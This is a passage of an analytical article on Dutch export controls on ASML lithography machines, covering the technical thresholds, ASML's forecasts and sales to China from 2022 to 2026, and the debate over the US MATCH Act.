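The 1.50 limit has a reasonable defence. With better overlay, more of the chips on a wafer work, and the advantage grows with each extra exposure. A chipmaker with older machines can make advanced chips, but it will probably waste more of them and pay more for each one that works. Immersion machines also make large numbers of ordinary chips, such as those for cars and household appliances, so controlling all these machines would have disrupted the supply chains that Schreinemacher wanted to spare.

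Chinese chipmakers could not have used all of the NXT:2000i's advantages, however. Shilov wrote that its overlay matched that of ASML's EUV machine at the time, and that it was meant for chipmakers who needed to combine different types of machine on one chip. Chinese chipmakers had no EUV machines to combine it with. They would still have benefited from its better alignment between immersion layers, but upgrading from an NXT:1980i would probably have helped them less than it helped TSMC.

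The strongest evidence against the 2023 limit is that the Dutch government changed it after a year and gave almost the same security reason. Nothing in the 2024 note suggests that the NXT:1980i had become more capable. The 2023 limit is easier to understand as a compromise over how much of ASML's trade to restrict than as a technical boundary between military and ordinary chips.

The 2.40 limit has a similar weakness. The NXT:1965Ci falls outside it by 0.1 nanometres but has the same numerical aperture as the listed models, and ASML markets it for repeated exposures on chips of the "sub 20 nm" generations. Making 7-nanometre chips on this less accurate machine would be considerably harder, but the difference is again one of cost and yield. Some American lawmakers want to end such distinctions with a bill, the MATCH Act. The current Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said the bill goes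 "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

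## What ASML expected and what happened to its sales in China

On 8 March 2023, the day Schreinemacher sent parliament her plan, ASML told investors that it did not expect the measures to have a material effect on its financial outlook for 2023 or on the longer-term scenarios it had presented the previous November, according to its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023). In financial reporting, a "material" change is one big enough to matter to investors. The forecast covered ASML's whole business, so it did not rule out a real loss in China.

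### The forecasts of March and June 2023

Part of ASML's reasoning was that the controls would cover few machines. The government had so far spoken only of the "most advanced" immersion machines, without defining them. ASML took this to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, which it already called "critical immersion" in investor presentations. It added that customers who mainly make older kinds of chip were well served by less advanced machines, which they could still buy.

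ASML said it had based its longer-term scenarios mainly on global demand and technology trends, not on detailed assumptions about where customers would be. In effect, ASML was assuming that if China could not equip a new factory, a company elsewhere would build one and buy ASML's machines for it. That was a fair assumption for a company with only one rival in immersion lithography, but it would fail if Chinese firms learned to make such machines themselves.

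On 30 June, ASML confirmed its March forecast. The regulation had now been published, so the company no longer had to guess which models needed a licence. It repeated its points about scope and global demand but dropped the one about customers making older chips. It also dropped its "expectation of the Dutch government's licensing policy", which it had listed among the grounds for the forecast in March. ASML never said publicly what policy it expected, and in June it said only that the government would decide case by case.

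The 2023 part of the forecast was easy to meet because the regulation applied for only the last four months of the year, and ASML had licences to ship listed machines to China for most or all of that time. ASML (2024) reported that its total sales grew by 30 percent in 2023, to €27.6 billion.

### The guidance of January 2024

In January 2024, after those licences had run out, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told investors that the company would not get licences to ship the NXT:2000i and later models to China that year. He also expected "a handful" of Chinese factories to be refused the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The American and Dutch governments had told ASML as much in 2023 and had since confirmed it. He said the controls together would affect about 10 to 15 percent of ASML's sales in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Not Expecting Licenses for Several Chip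 Equipment Exports to China*.

That estimate combines the effects of Dutch and American rules, since the limits on the two older models came from the American rule of October 2023. Dassen did not say how much each contributed.

Dassen's estimate of 10 to 15 percent described the part of ASML's Chinese business that the controls would hit. On the same call, he said that demand in China for less advanced machines remained "very, very solid", so sales there could still grow despite the loss. TechNode's *ASML forecasts 10%-15% sales drop in Chinese market this year* (2024) instead presented the estimate as a forecast that sales would fall.

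The sums are small compared with ASML's total sales. ASML's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) gives net sales of €27.6 billion, and the technology site TechPowerUp quotes the report as attributing 26.3 percent of them to China, which is about €7.2 billion. If 2023 is the baseline, 10 to 15 percent of sales to China is €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion, or 2.6 to 3.9 percent of ASML's total. At €80 million to €90 million per machine, that would be about 8 to 14 machines, compared with the 449 lithography machines, new and used, that ASML sold in 2023.

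Many news reports gave China's share in 2023 as 29 percent instead. This is its share of system sales, which include machines but not servicing and upgrades. Counterpoint Research labelled the figure correctly, but the research firm TrendForce called it a share of revenue. ASML's *Summary US GAAP Consolidated Statements of Operations* puts system sales at €21.9 billion, so Chinese customers bought about €6.4 billion of machines. The remaining €0.9 billion or so from China would be servicing and upgrades.

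The January guidance is consistent with the 2023 forecasts. Most investors would probably not consider a loss of under 4 percent material, and some of it came from an American rule that did not exist when ASML made those forecasts.

### Why sales to China rose in 2023

China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's system sales in 2022 according to TrendForce, or 15 percent according to Counterpoint. System sales to China rose from about €2.2 billion that year to €6.4 billion in 2023, the year the Netherlands restricted them. That increase made up nearly two-thirds of the growth in ASML's system sales worldwide.

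Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, wrote in the annual report that Chinese customers had received far fewer machines over the previous two years than they had ordered, because world demand exceeded supply. According to ASML, other customers postponed deliveries in 2023 because some of their factories were not ready and demand for electronics had weakened after the pandemic, so the company sent the machines to China instead. Wennink and Dassen said the machines were mostly for mature and "mid-critical" chipmaking, which does not need the most advanced equipment.

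This explains well enough why ASML had so many machines to deliver, but not why Chinese chipmakers had ordered so many. One possible reason is stockpiling, since a chipmaker that expects new controls has reason to buy early.

According to TrendForce, China's share of ASML's machine sales was 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023 and 39 percent in the fourth. Combined with ASML's quarterly sales, those figures imply a share of about 15 percent in the first half, so nearly three-quarters of the year's machine sales to China came in the six months after the regulation was published. This timing is consistent with the regulation having prompted purchases, but ASML could have produced the same pattern by working through its backlog as other customers' delays freed up machines.

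The dates of the orders don't settle whether they were precautionary either. In TrendForce's summary, Dassen attributes the sales to orders received "at the end of 2022", while Export Compliance Daily reports him saying that customers had placed many of them by then. Orders from the last months of 2022 could easily have been precautionary, because the American rules had just come out in October and Dutch newspapers were already reporting a deal with Washington. But Wennink's account of two years of short deliveries suggests that many of the orders were older.

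Most of the machines were for less advanced chips, but Chinese companies still had reason to stockpile machines that were not yet on the list. Those that bought the NXT:1980i in 2023, for example, avoided the Dutch licence requirement that followed in September 2024. Stockpiling probably contributed to the rise in sales, but nobody has published an estimate of how much, and the backlog could account for a large part of it.

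### After 2023

ASML's sales in China rose after the deadline passed, when they should have dropped if Chinese chipmakers had mainly been buying ahead of it. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026), citing the broadcaster NOS, put ASML's earnings from China over the previous three years at €27 billion, or between 26 and 36 percent of its revenue. Subtracting €7.2 billion for 2023 leaves almost €20 billion for 2024 and 2025, or nearly €10 billion a year.

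The low end of that range matches 2023. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a figure of nearly a third for 2025, so the peak of 36 percent must be from 2024, the first full year of the regulation. Quell reported in November that ASML expects around 20 percent for 2026.

| Year | China's share | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | system sales |
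| 2023 | 29% | system sales |
| 2023 | 26.3% | all sales |
| 2024 | about 36% | all sales |
| 2025 | nearly a third | revenue, as reported in the press |
| 2026 | around 20% (ASML's forecast) | all sales |

Much of the drop in China's share of ASML's sales in 2026 comes from growth elsewhere rather than from the export controls. Demand for AI chips brought ASML record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter. If China accounted for a fifth of that, it would have spent about €2.3 billion, not far below its quarterly average of €2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, even though its share would have fallen by a third or more.

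None of these totals isolates the regulation's effect. They do not show which models Chinese customers bought, or which ones they would have bought without the regulation. A chipmaker that could not get an NXT:2000i in early 2024 might have ordered an NXT:1980i instead, and that order would still count as a sale to China. While machines were scarce, ASML could also sell the NXT:2000i to another customer, in which case the regulation changed who got the machine but cost ASML little. American rules and later additions to the Dutch list also affected these sales.

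The best available figure is still Dassen's forecast of a 10 to 15 percent loss, which includes the effect of the American rule. ASML must therefore have expected to lose a smaller share to the Dutch list alone.

### The MATCH Act

A bill before the US Congress would go much further. Sponsors from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. According to Stanciuc, the bill would cover more DUV machines than the Dutch rules do.

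The MATCH Act would also bar ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. Under the Dutch regulation, the government can still license the parts and software for that work. Because the machines need regular maintenance, a ban would threaten the factories' output as well as ASML's servicing income. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That is close to ASML's total annual sales in China and many times what Dassen expected to lose in 2024.

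Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs the bill, summed up the case for it as "don't send equipment to make those chips to China". Some supporters also doubt that the present controls work. According to NL Times, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in June that one of ASML's most sophisticated machines had reached China despite the controls, and ASML denied it.

Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, writes that China's own new immersion machines are not ready for production, but that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up their development. Chiu thinks existing American export rules already offer a way to respond, so the argument supports restricting servicing more than it supports the bill.

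Dassen argued nearly the opposite in October, saying that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in that view, but it is plausible, since a chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk using an unproven Chinese machine. Both effects are probably real, but Chinese chipmakers already have strong reasons to want domestic machines, so a ban might add less to their motivation than Dassen suggests.

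The Dutch government has objected mainly that the bill would take decisions about ASML's sales away from the Netherlands. Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, said in Washington in June that export controls work best when countries cooperate "out of conviction", and that the Netherlands decides what ASML may sell. In November the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures, meaning rules that one country imposes on companies in another, "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed. He said the cabinet was working with Brussels, because the bill would affect the whole EU, and preparing in case it became law.

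Prime Minister Rob Jetten then called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026)). The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress that the United States risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)).

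These appeals came late, as lawmakers had been trying since the summer to add the MATCH Act and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill, and China had denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July. Dassen still hoped in October that American politicians would reconsider after the midterm elections (Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026)). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

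Faisal (2026) wrote the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress had not yet voted, but it had passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal also reported that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned outright. That would bring the bill closer to the Dutch system of case-by-case licences, but it would not answer the Dutch objection, because the United States would grant the licences.
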